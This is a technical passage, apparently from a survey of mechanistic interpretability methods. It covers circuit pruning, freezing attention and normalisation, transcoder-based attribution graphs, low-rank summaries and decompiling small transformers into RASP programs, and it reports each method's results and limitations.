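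A third approach learns which connections to keep. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, leave the model's weights alone and give each connection from component j to component i a number z_ji between 0 and 1, called a mask. The input to component i becomes

Σ_j [ z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j ]

where y_j is the output of component j on the real prompt and ỹ_j is its output on an altered prompt, for example one with other names. A mask of 1 keeps the connection and a mask of 0 resample-ablates it. Because the masks can take values in between, gradient descent can adjust all of them together. The aim is to find the circuit C within the full graph G that minimises

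average over (x, x̃) of KL( p_G(· | x) ‖ p_C(· | x, x̃) ), subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

Here p_G and p_C are the output probabilities of the full model and the circuit, |G| and |C| are their numbers of connections, and c is the share of connections to remove. At the end, the masks are rounded to 0 or 1.

The learned circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with 200 training prompts and 96.6% of connections removed. The divergence was 0.92 for greedy search and 3.47 for the gradient estimate. Learning the circuit took 46 minutes, compared with over five hours for greedy search and 21 seconds for the gradient estimate. Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate prompts for testing, which earlier work had not done.

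They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, on expressions such as "(not False) and False". A circuit of 1,041 connections, under 0.03% of the total, was right 79.25% of the time when the prompt gave instructions, compared with 82% for the full model. However, the two gave the same answer on only 90% of prompts. Some of the circuit's different answers corrected the model's mistakes and others introduced new ones, so comparing accuracy alone overstates how similar they are.

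Edge Pruning circuits aren't effective models as they stand, because they rely on resample ablation. Replacing each ỹ_j with a stored constant would turn a circuit into an effective model, but this changes the ablation, which by Miller and colleagues' argument would require measuring the agreement again.

### Whether the mask creates the behaviour

A search over masks is a form of training. It changes no weights, but it picks the best-scoring subnetwork from an enormous number of them, and that subnetwork might do the task in a way the original model never does. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan et al., 2020) searched a large image classifier with random, untrained weights and found a subnetwork that matched a smaller trained classifier on a standard image recognition test. The full random network had no such ability, so the selection must have created it.

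Comparing the number of bits needed to specify a mask with the number in the training answers gives a rough idea of whether the mask could have memorised them. Specifying 1,041 connections out of 3,872,820 takes about 14,000 bits. Bhaskar and colleagues trained on 3,840 true-or-false expressions, whose answers contain at most 3,840 bits, so the mask could in principle memorise them all. Good performance on unseen expressions makes memorisation unlikely, but a mask can also create a method that works on new prompts.

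The natural control is to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights, using the same architecture, training prompts and number of retained connections. If the random copy does about as well, the result reflects the search, but if it does much worse, the trained weights must be contributing something. Bhaskar and colleagues report that their circuits vary little with the random starting values of the masks. This suggests that the search is stable, but it doesn't replace the control, because every run used the trained weights.

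The random-weight control can't rule out that a mask combines pieces of the original model in a new way, because trained weights contain more useful pieces than random ones. A second check is to ablate the selected parts in the original model. If the behaviour survives, the model has another way of producing it, which it may use instead of the selected parts or only as a backup.

### Deleting the rest for good

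Most circuit software leaves the ablated parts in memory and overwrites their outputs during each run, which makes the model slower. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2025) delete these parts instead. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so mean-ablating a component is the same as adding a fixed vector. The authors store that vector and discard the component's weights. The result is a smaller network that runs by itself, with the remaining weights unchanged. It is an effective model in the full sense if its answers agree with the original's.

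Their greedy search removes whole components. It goes through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first, ablating each attention head and, optionally, each MLP layer. It deletes a component if ablating it raises the KL divergence from the original model by less than a threshold. The search needs only a few hundred prompts and no further training. The table shows the results with mean ablation, and the sizes exclude the embedding and unembedding.

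| Task | Parts the search may delete | Reduction in parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third letter of an acronym | heads | 32.9% | 99.9% |
| Third letter of an acronym | heads and MLP layers | 63.7% | 78.6% |
| Indirect object identification | heads | 28.7% | 100% |
| Indirect object identification | heads and MLP layers | 72.3% | 96.5% |
| A later year than the one given | heads | 32.7% | 100% |
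| A later year than the one given | heads and MLP layers | 82.8% | 99.8% |

Attention heads hold only a third of these parameters, so deleting heads alone can't remove more than that. On the acronym task, the search came close to this limit, leaving two of the 144 heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues say that the extracted networks also run faster, as expected with whole components removed. Zero ablation worked much worse, shrinking the model by about 20% at most on the acronym task before accuracy collapsed. The deleted components must therefore have been supplying constants that the rest of the model relied on.

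On the indirect-object task, the network with 96.5% accuracy keeps only about nine of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads contribute very little and that an average can replace others. Accuracy also doesn't depend on heads that only widen the gap between the names.

The worry about masks is smaller here because the search makes only 156 decisions to keep or delete, one for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so the whole selection fits in 156 bits. García-Carrasco and colleagues also trained small student models, similar in size to the extracted network, on the same few prompts. The students scored about 2% on the indirect-object task, which suggests that the extracted network's ability came from GPT-2 and not from the prompts. On the year task, students reached 78% and 93%, so the comparison is weaker evidence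 there.

### Making the model sparse first

All of these methods start from the original model, but one can instead train a model that is easier to separate into parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

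They then extracted a circuit for each of 20 simple tasks by learning masks over small parts, such as single neurons and the individual dimensions that a component reads from or writes to. Each mask is either on or off, which makes it a step function with no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The search minimises the task error plus the size of the circuit. Deleted parts are set to their average value over the pretraining data. This is a stricter test than using the average over the task's own prompts, because the pretraining average doesn't preserve what only those prompts have in common. At equal task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary dense model with the same pretraining loss.

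One of these circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, is small enough to describe completely. It closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second's output from there to the end of the text, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

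The search optimizes for success at the task rather than agreement with the unpruned model, so there is more reason to worry that pruning created the circuit's behaviour. However, when Gao and colleagues ablated the circuits inside the full sparse models, performance fell severely. They also found that a circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal over the text, and from this they correctly predicted that the unpruned model would make mistakes on very long lists.

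These are effective models of the sparse transformers, which are used only for this kind of research. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable systems. To study an existing dense model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the sparse model and bridges so that runs switching between the two models would give the dense model's output. In one test, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and they shifted the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark towards "single". When they carried that change across a bridge, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of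 code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. A bridged model is still a student with its own weights, though it has to match its teacher's internal activations as well as its answers.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a pretrained model and make only its attention sparse. They add a gate to every attention weight that either lets information through from one token to another or blocks it. Further training then solves

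minimise Σ_l E|A_l|, subject to CE ≤ τ

where |A_l| is the number of open gates in layer l, CE is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and τ is a limit close to the original model's loss. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, with its loss rising from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29.

Extraction became easier after this training. The original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones, and 5.4 to 97 times as many attention connections, to account for 90% of the logit difference on several tasks. For copying a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads and the original needed 61. Draye and colleagues take results like these to suggest that much of a transformer's attention is redundant. But the training changed the weights, so the nine heads are part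 of an effective model of the new network, not the original. The new network may use the original method with the redundancy removed, or it may have learned to copy in another way. Its loss is almost equal to the original's, which is compatible with both explanations.

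## Freezing attention patterns and normalisation

Freezing removes less than ablation does. It holds constant only an attention head's pattern, or the number a normalisation step divides by. These are the only sources of non-linearity in the two operations, so freezing them makes the operations linear and much easier to analyse.

### What becomes linear

An attention head uses the residual stream twice. To form its pattern, it converts the vector at the current position i into a query and the vector at each position j that it can read into a key. The score for reading from j is

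s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

where d is the number of entries in a query. A softmax over j turns the scores into the weights A_ij. The second use is for the content the head moves. With the A_ij held constant, the output h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j contains x only there, multiplied by fixed numbers and matrices. So h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y), and doubling the stream doubles the output. Neither holds for an ordinary head. Doubling the vectors it compares multiplies every score by four, which changes the pattern.

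Normalisation works similarly. Suppose two components write (3, 0) and (0, 4) to a two-dimensional stream, and the next layer divides its input by its length. The sum (3, 4) has length 5, so the layer receives (0.6, 0.8). Normalising the two contributions separately would give (1, 0) and (0, 1), which sum to (1, 1) instead. If we fix the divisor at 5, the contributions become (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), which sum to the correct input. Some versions of normalisation also subtract the average of the vector's entries, but that step is already linear and needs no freezing.

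Fixing the divisor can give misleading results when a component is removed. Without the second component, the real divisor would fall to 3 and the layer would receive (1, 0). With the divisor frozen at 5, the layer receives (0.6, 0) instead.

Now take a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and freeze both patterns and all normalisation. Let F₁ and F₂ be the resulting linear maps, acting on the stream at all positions together, and let x be the token embeddings. The final stream is

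(1 + F₂)(1 + F₁) x = x + F₁x + F₂x + F₂F₁x

The four terms are the routes from input to output: straight through, via either layer alone, and via both. Each term is linear in x, so it splits into one contribution per token, and we can calculate exactly how much each token contributed to a logit by each route. With more layers, there are too many routes to list. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹², about 23 trillion, before counting the positions each route could pass through. But one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, can sum them all.

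MLP layers interrupt the trace because their neurons are non-linear. A researcher can treat each MLP layer's output as a new starting point, but the trace stops there and does not reach the tokens. The researcher can instead replace the layer or freeze something inside it as well.

### One prompt or an average

Freezing requires choosing values for the constants. Suppose a head reads from two tokens, and its OV map turns the first into 10 and the second into 2 (single numbers, for simplicity). Its attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1 on prompt A, and 0.5 and 0.5 on prompt B, so the average pattern is 0.7 and 0.3.

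| | Actual output | Pattern frozen at prompt A's | Pattern frozen at the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 9.2 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Prompt B | 6.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 |

Freezing the attention pattern at prompt A's values reproduces the output on prompt A exactly but can be wrong on other prompts. On prompt B, the error is 3.2. Freezing the pattern at the average gives an error of 1.6 on both prompts. With two tokens, the error is the change in the first token's weight times the difference between what the tokens supply, which is 0.2 × 8 when freezing at the average. The error is small if the pattern hardly varies or if the tokens supply nearly the same thing.

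The two errors in the table cancel, but this doesn't always happen. If prompt B's token values were swapped, to 2 and 10, its actual output would still be 6.0, but the average pattern would give 4.4. The average pattern's outputs for both prompts would then be 1.6 too low. An average pattern preserves the average output only when the attention weights are uncorrelated with the values they multiply.

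Only averaged freezing can produce an effective model. Per-prompt freezing needs the original model to run on every new prompt to supply the constants, so it fails the test of deleting the rest of the model. Also, if a head finds the answer by attending to the right place, a pattern recorded on that prompt already contains the answer, whereas an average over many prompts doesn't. The small loss of accuracy from averaged freezing in the athletes model therefore shows that the way those early patterns vary between two-token names contributes little to recalling the sport.

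### Anthropic's replacement models

The best-known use of per-prompt freezing comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They dealt with the MLP layers by training a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates all of them using features, units that are mostly inactive and that often respond to something a person can name. At layer l, the features and the imitated MLP output are

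a_l = JumpReLU(W_l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} D_{k→l} a_k

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The matrix D_{k→l} describes what the features of layer k write into layer l, so one feature can contribute to many later layers. Training penalises the difference between ŷ_l and the real MLP output, as well as the number and strength of active features.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and call the result the replacement model. Attention still runs normally, and nothing is frozen. With 10 million features, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Still, small errors in one layer feed into the next and accumulate.

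They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and hold both fixed. They also record the error y_l − ŷ_l at every layer and position and add it back as a constant. All activations and logits then match the original's exactly.

This match is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't measure the transcoder's quality. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the error terms would then contain the entire MLP output. The replacement score is more informative. It is the share of influence from the tokens to the answer that travels only through features, not error terms. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for transcoders that each imitate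 a single layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a further gain of 0.04, averaged over 100 prompts, from letting the number of active features vary between layers.

With everything else frozen, the only non-linear steps left are the features' thresholds. The input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, which Ameisen and colleagues draw as the edges of an attribution graph. One of their examples, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", is close to the athlete task. Its graph has two main paths, one from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the logits of sports in general, and the other from the name to features for basketball. Suppressing the features on either path changed the basketball logit a lot and had a smaller effect on the other path. This fits the Google DeepMind team's guess that the context of its prompts raises all sports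 together while the name determines which one ranks highest.

### How far the interventions support the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs against the original model. Across 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the model and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs capture many of the important influences.

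Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed. If feature A excites B and B excites C in the graph, suppressing A nearly always reduces B, because the edge from A to B is a fixed linear effect. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether C also falls.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. The size of the effects became especially inaccurate, which they suspect is due to the frozen normalisation. That seems plausible, because adding a large vector in an ordinary model also raises the normalisation divisor, which limits the vector's effect, whereas a frozen divisor stays the same however large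 the vector is.

In all these tests, the original model's attention patterns were frozen too. The experiments therefore support the graphs' account of what happens *given* those patterns. They can't show whether changing a feature would have made some head attend elsewhere and so changed the answer by a route missing from the graph.

### A whole model as one linear map

One can also avoid training a transcoder and freeze part of the MLP layers instead. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, does this for several families of open models. Their neurons use functions such as

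Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(βz)

Golden holds the sigmoid factor at its value on the current prompt, which leaves a constant times z. With attention patterns and normalisation frozen as well, the whole model becomes a sum of one matrix per token:

y = Σ_i J_i x_i

Here x_i is the embedding of token i and y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. The sum reproduces y in models up to Qwen 3 14B with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is essentially the precision of the arithmetic. The matrices have to be recomputed for every prompt, which takes about 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B when the prompt has eight tokens.

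A frozen function can match the original exactly at one input and still predict poorly what a small change to that input does. Take f(x) = x², written as x · x, and freeze the first factor at x = 3. The frozen function is 3x, which gives the correct 9 at x = 3. At x = 3.1, the true value is 9.61, but the frozen function gives 9.3. The ordinary tangent line, 9 + 6(x − 3), is much closer at 9.6. Language models have the same problem. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), Golden notes that the matrices are extremely different even a short distance from the original input.

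The matrices aren't unique either. Llama 3's MLP layers multiply two quantities, Swish(Wx) and Zx, and Golden freezes the first and leaves the second free. One could instead freeze Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish, leaving Wx free. The output would still be exact, but the matrices would differ and would divide the credit between the tokens differently. We can't use exactness to decide which division is right, so any interpretation of the matrices needs other support.

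For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden finds that the matrices are close to low rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of what they do. Those directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "most", and "most" is the word Llama 3.2 3B predicts next. In pilot trials, Golden took a matrix computed partway through a model on "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into runs on unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. So the matrix carries something the model can use on another prompt, although these are a few selected examples.

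### Why did the head attend there?

The main objection to freezing attention patterns is that they may be the interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, and say that in many cases the problem makes their graphs "essentially useless". In one of their examples, the prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". But the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is what needs explaining.

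The problem is more obvious with a multiple-choice question. When asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B", and the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question. But all three option letters were in the question, and the model chose between them through its attention patterns. The method treats those patterns as constants, so the graph doesn't show why the model chose B.

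Anthropic's reply came in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the formula for the score, which is linear in the query-side vector and linear in the key-side vector. They use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to write a stream vector as a sum of a few features plus an error. If position i has features v_f with strengths a_f, and position j has features v_g with strengths b_g, then

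s_ij = Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (W_Q v_f) · (W_K v_g) / √d + terms with a bias or an error

Each term is an interaction between one feature at the reading position and one at the position it reads from, and the researcher sorts the terms by size. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for a single pair of positions.

We also need to know which heads matter. Kamath and colleagues split each edge of the graph into the amount each head carries. They place features at every layer so that an edge crosses only one attention layer at a time, which avoids the trillions of possible routes through many layers.

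This gives a reasonably full account of the Aunt Sally example. Some heads first copy "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token. At the second "Aunt", other heads then favour names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of the important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the remaining attention patterns, perhaps because other heads would otherwise compensate. Freezing during an experiment can therefore make a group of heads look more indispensable than it is.

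On the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and experiments that moved this feature between the options supported this explanation. Error terms obscure the earlier steps, so it remains unclear how the model determines that 1945 is correct.

Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one stated, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another does so when they don't. The features these heads read are much the same for "yellow" and "red", so a graph with frozen attention patterns misses the difference. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in what the heads use to form those patterns changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

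This still explains attention scores rather than attention patterns. After the softmax, a score of 5 gives a weight of 98% if the only other position scores 1, but 50% if it also scores 5. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may therefore need to know why it didn't attend to the others, and Kamath and colleagues have to look for that by hand. They also don't account for the effect of token positions. Using autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders also means that the contributions that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

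### Work since then

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends per-prompt freezing to models that take images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to models that generate images. Both still take the attention pattern as given.

Other researchers have tried to make the patterns themselves easier to explain. Further training for sparse attention, as in Draye and colleagues' work, also helps with this. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that, across ten attribution graphs, the retrained GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the ordinary one to account for 90% of the attention-related contributions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do not retrain the model but look for small subspaces in which queries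 and keys must align to produce a high score. In large language models they find subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, which is how a model tracks which items belong together.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) offers a split that bears directly on averaged freezing. It writes each query as an average query plus a specific part, does the same for each key, and multiplies out:

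(q̄ + δq) · (k̄ + δk) = q̄ · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · k̄ + δq · δk

The first term shows whether the head attends evenly over the text or mainly to the last few tokens, regardless of their content. The second shows which tokens attract attention whatever the query, and the last shows which particular pairs of tokens do. If the first term dominates, replacing the head's pattern with an average should change little, provided the prompts line up position by position. A head that finds "Sally" by matching an earlier "Aunt" depends on the token-specific terms, and averaging its pattern over prompts with the name in different places would stop it from finding the name.

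## Summarising components by simpler functions

Summarising goes further than freezing because it replaces a component's own computation with another function. The replacement can range from a table of inputs and outputs, which assumes almost nothing about how the component works, to a short program meant as a complete account of it. A replacement that assumes more can fail in more ways, but a researcher learns more if it succeeds.

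### Lookup tables

A lookup table stores a component's output for every input in a finite set U:

T[u] = f(u) for every u in U

The table for MLP 0 in the athlete model was of this kind. GPT-2 small nearly allows the same thing. Its MLP 0 runs after the first attention layer, so its output can depend on earlier tokens, but with that attention ablated it depends only on the current one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, call the resulting vectors the model's effective embedding. They also deleted the ordinary embedding from the residual stream just after MLP 0 and ran GPT-2 small on 3,000 documents. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers can evidently do without it. (Attention was still running in that test, so it doesn't show that a table would do as well.)

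A table is always exact on U, however the network computes its outputs, so it explains little about the computation. A network that multiplies two digits and one that has memorised the products have the same 100-row table. A table also has no output for inputs outside U, and its size grows quickly with the number of tokens in each input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table over single tokens has 50,000 rows and a table over ordered pairs has 2.5 billion.

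The choice of U is the informative part. Pythia's MLP 0 needs only the current token, which is a fact about how information moves through the model whether or not anyone writes out the table.

### Linear maps

A linear map, ŷ = Wx + b, assumes that the contributions of different parts of the input simply add up. Sometimes W comes straight from the original's weights, as in the probe built from L16H20. Otherwise one can fit it to examples:

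(W, b) = argmin of the average of ‖f(x) − Wx − b‖²

Normalisation is a natural candidate, since only its divisor makes it non-linear. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, replaced every normalisation step in a set of small transformers with

(x − x̄) γ′ + β

where x̄ is the average of the vector's entries, β is the step's original bias, and γ′ is a constant scale that takes the place of the division. They trained γ′ to keep the model's output close to the original's in KL divergence. One value has to serve every prompt, so this is like averaged freezing with a fitted constant.

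The replacement worked for most of the models that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on, but its failures are hard to predict. For strings of nested brackets, it worked in the models Huang and colleagues kept for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, but failed in the one for depth 3. Depth 3 isn't special in any obvious way, so the failure probably comes from that particular trained network rather than the task.

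### A few dimensions

A low-rank summary keeps the component but lets only a few directions of its input or output through:

x ≈ μ + B Bᵀ (x − μ)

Here μ is an average and B has r perpendicular columns of length one. If x has 128 entries and r is 3, three numbers replace the original 128. This assumes that variation along the other 125 directions doesn't matter for the task.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried this on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. To answer one, a model has to identify the right answer and find its letter, and finding the letter can be difficult. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when scored on the text of the answer. The 70-billion-parameter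 model scored 68% on letters and 65% on text.

Lieberum and colleagues left aside how Chinchilla knows the answer and looked at how it finds the letter. A few attention heads, which they call correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit. For each of these heads, they collected queries at the end of the prompt and keys at the four letters, using 1,024 prompts. They then split each query and key into an average and a prompt-specific part, δq and δk. Only the product of the two specific parts carried much information about which letter was right, so they compressed those parts to three dimensions:

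δq · δk ≈ (Bᵀ δq) · (Bᵀ δk)

The three dimensions captured only 65% to 80% of the variance. Even so, patching in attention computed from them gave the same loss as patching in the full attention.

The main finding is that the head could do without all but three of its dimensions. The number three itself is not very surprising, since there were four letters and four points always lie in a three-dimensional space. The keys formed four tight clusters, one per letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. With ten options, the head might need nine dimensions.

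Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode something like "nth item in a list", in which case they should also work for other labels. Changing the punctuation between options or removing the opening sentence made no significant difference. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, however, the same three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the right directions but lay closer to the average. Labels from 1 to 4 gave no useful test, because Chinchilla itself did badly on them and the heads barely attended to the numbers. The three dimensions therefore seem to mix a general feature for an item's place in the list with something specific to A, B, C and D. Compressing what the heads *copy* to three dimensions failed completely on new labels, as expected, since those directions were fitted to four particular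 letters.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, take the directions from the weights instead of from activations. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They multiply each term by a mask m_k between 0 and 1:

W̃ = Σ_k m_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Term k reads from direction v_k and writes to direction u_k with strength σ_k. Training then optimises the masks to keep the KL divergence from GPT-2 small low while letting through as few directions as possible.

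| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| A later year than the one given | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked and full models have the same top answer. The score of 0.33 for years could reflect only small differences between the models, because many years are correct on any given prompt and a small shift in probabilities can change which comes first.

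Some of the surviving directions are easy to describe. In one head that copies names in the indirect-object task, one direction separates people's names from words for actions, and another responds almost only to the first token of the text. This is decent evidence that a single head does several jobs, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally justify expecting singular directions to line up with those jobs. The decomposition always returns directions at right angles, even if the directions the network uses for different jobs are not.

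In the MLP layers and the attention heads' outputs, the masked directions carry activations from an altered prompt instead of being deleted, so every run still needs the original model. GPT-2 small has roughly 37,000 of these directions, and 9% of them would be over 3,000.

### A stated rule

A rule describes what a component does in terms a person can check. To test a rule, a researcher can remove all of the component's behaviour that doesn't follow it, then measure how much of the effect remains.

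McDougall and colleagues proposed a simple rule for attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 small, called copy suppression, in which the head finds tokens that the model is about to repeat and suppresses them. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and reduces its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

The test restricts both where the head reads and what it writes. Leaving out some constants, the restricted output at position i is

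h_i = Σ_{j in K_i} A_ij · min(0, r_j · û_j) û_j

The set K_i contains the 5% of earlier tokens with the highest predicted probability of coming next at that depth. The vector r_j is what the head would write after reading position j, and û_j is the unembedding vector of the token there, scaled to length one. The minimum keeps a contribution only if it lowers that token's own logit. So if the head reads "love" and raises the logit of "hate", the restricted version loses that effect. Tokens outside K_i contribute only their average.

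The score compares two average KL divergences from the full model, one with the head restricted to the rule and one with its direct contribution to the logits mean-ablated:

effect explained = 1 − D_rule / D_mean

On a large sample of web text, restricting both what the head writes and where it reads kept 76.9% of its effect. Restricting only what it writes kept 81.1%, and restricting only where it reads kept 95.2%. Ordinary text of all kinds is a much harder test than a narrow task, where a rule might appear to describe the head but fail elsewhere.

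Other heads' scores are a better baseline for the 76.9% than zero is. McDougall and colleagues applied the same restriction to every head in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, but many others also kept over 50%, including heads that aren't thought to suppress copying. This is partly because the restricted head still uses the original's attention weights and the original strength of each contribution, so the rule doesn't have to predict them. When McDougall and colleagues also limited L10H7's queries to directions for predicted tokens, the head kept 25% of its effect, or 61% after an adjustment.

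The share of the effect preserved also depends on how it is measured. The restricted head preserves 82% of L10H7's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when every change counts as positive. L10H7 hurts the model's prediction almost as often as it helps. If the restriction raises the loss by 0.1 on one token and lowers it by 0.1 on another, the net change is zero even though both predictions changed.

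McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly. The rule is good evidence about what L10H7 mainly does, but replacing the head with the rule would also require a formula for A_ij.

### A program

RASP is a small programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Researchers had already used it to show what transformers can compute, and had conjectured that a transformer will handle longer inputs than it was trained on if a short RASP program solves the task. Huang and colleagues instead extracted programs from trained models.

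Their dialect starts with two variables at each position, the token's identity and the position's number. It has four operations:

- *select* scores how strongly position i should read from position s, as v_q(i)ᵀ A v_k(s);
- *aggregate* turns the scores into weights with a softmax and averages a variable over earlier positions;
- an *element-wise operation* applies any function at each position separately, as an MLP layer does;
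- *project* turns a variable into logits.

The first stage of the extraction translates the model into a program. In the first layer, the residual stream is a token embedding E plus a position embedding P, so an attention score expands into four terms, one for each pairing of a token or position on the query side with a token or position on the key side. The matrix for the token–token term is Eᵀ Qᵀ K E, where Q and K produce the head's queries and keys. Each entry of this matrix is the score between two named tokens, which a person can read, whereas the entries of Q and K can't be interpreted by themselves. If normalisation is linear, the translated program computes exactly what the model does.

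But the program grows exponentially with depth, because every path through the model gets its own variable. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the program was 56 lines long for a one-layer model with four heads and 16,201,616 lines long for a four-layer model.

The second stage shortens the program using trainable gates that remove lines, much as masks remove connections in a circuit, while a penalty keeps the output close to the original's. The method then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with standard ones from a library, such as "the two tokens are equal" or "one position earlier". Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches every token of the model's answer on at least 90% of inputs. Both models for the most-frequent-character task were reduced to the same three lines, which average the tokens into a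 histogram and use it to set the logits.

The program for copying a string without repeated tokens first stores, at every position, the token that came just before. It then finds the position whose stored token equals the current one and outputs the token at that position. Suppose the string is K, D, R and the model has just written K. The position that stores K is the one holding D, so the next output is D. A special case for the separator starts the copy. Researchers had already found attention heads that work this way in language models and named them induction heads, but here the procedure recovered the mechanism automatically.

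For brackets nested at most four deep, the program has four lines. It computes what fractions of the text so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker, and uses them to determine what may come next. The fractions don't give counts directly, but the start marker occurs only once, so its fraction is the share of a single token, and the others can be measured against it. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the fractions are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so there is one more opening bracket than closing brackets. This surplus is less than four, so another opening bracket may follow. It is also more than zero, so a closing bracket may follow, but the text may not end.

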